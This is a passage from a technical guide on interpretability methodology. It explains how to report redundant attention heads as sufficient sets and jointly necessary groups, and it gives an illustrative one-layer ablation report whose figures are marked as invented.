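For a single layer, a stricter rule is to include every head that changes the output in at least one combination of the other heads. Because this rule applies to each head separately, only one set can satisfy it for given prompts, output measure, replacement values and cut-off. That set includes both A and B in the OR case and all three heads in the cancellation example. However, the rule takes 4,096 runs per prompt for a 12-head layer, and the resulting list does not show which heads can replace which.

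The alternative is to report every smallest set of heads that is enough for the behaviour. Within one layer, this also determines which groups are jointly necessary. Removing a group stops the behaviour exactly when no sufficient set survives intact, so a jointly necessary group must contain at least one head from every sufficient set:

| Readout | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest jointly necessary groups |
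|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | A; B | A and B |
| A and B are both needed | A and B | A; B |
| Any two of A, B and C are enough | A and B; A and C; B and C | A and B; A and C; B and C |

This relation assumes that restoring a head never harms the behaviour, so heads that work against the answer need separate treatment. It also requires measuring both columns in the same kind of run, with the other layers processing the behaviour prompt.

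For a few redundant heads in one layer, it is better to report all the sets. If a rule picked A over B, that choice would come from the rule rather than the network, and someone who then disabled A to stop the behaviour would fail. For a whole model, the list would be far too long. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most of several searches, which works for optional extras but can drop every member of a group of substitutes. Mahale proposes reporting the share of reasonable analyses that support the most common conclusion. In his study that share was 41%, below the 80% required by even his most lenient standard.

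### A model report for one layer

The example report below uses invented figures to show how to present such a result. The behaviour has a total effect of 4.0 logits, and layer 9 of the model has 12 heads. A head counts as sufficient here if the layer keeps at least 80% of its effect when the other 11 heads are set to their counterfactual values.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer effect | 1.6 logits, or 40% of the total effect (95% interval 34–46%, from resampling whole templates) |
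| Heads each sufficient | 9.2 keeps 88% of the layer effect and 9.7 keeps 81% |
| Heads jointly necessary | Replacing 9.2 and 9.7 together costs 1.4 logits (interval 1.2–1.6); replacing either alone costs 0.1 |
| Comparison with other heads | Among the 45 pairs of the other ten heads, the largest loss is 0.2 |
| Other replacement values | The joint loss is 1.3 with resampling and 1.2 with mean ablation |
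| New prompts | The joint loss is 1.3 on five templates that played no part in the selection |
| Backups found | Conditional co-ablation finds head 11.4: removing it costs nothing in the intact model and 0.4 once 9.2 and 9.7 are gone |
| Heads working against the answer | None in layer 9 above 0.1 logits when replaced alone |
| Tests not run | Other groups of three or more heads, compensation by MLPs, retrained models |
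| Conclusion | Layer 9 needs 9.2 or 9.7 for most of its effect, and the tests give no reason to name only one of them |
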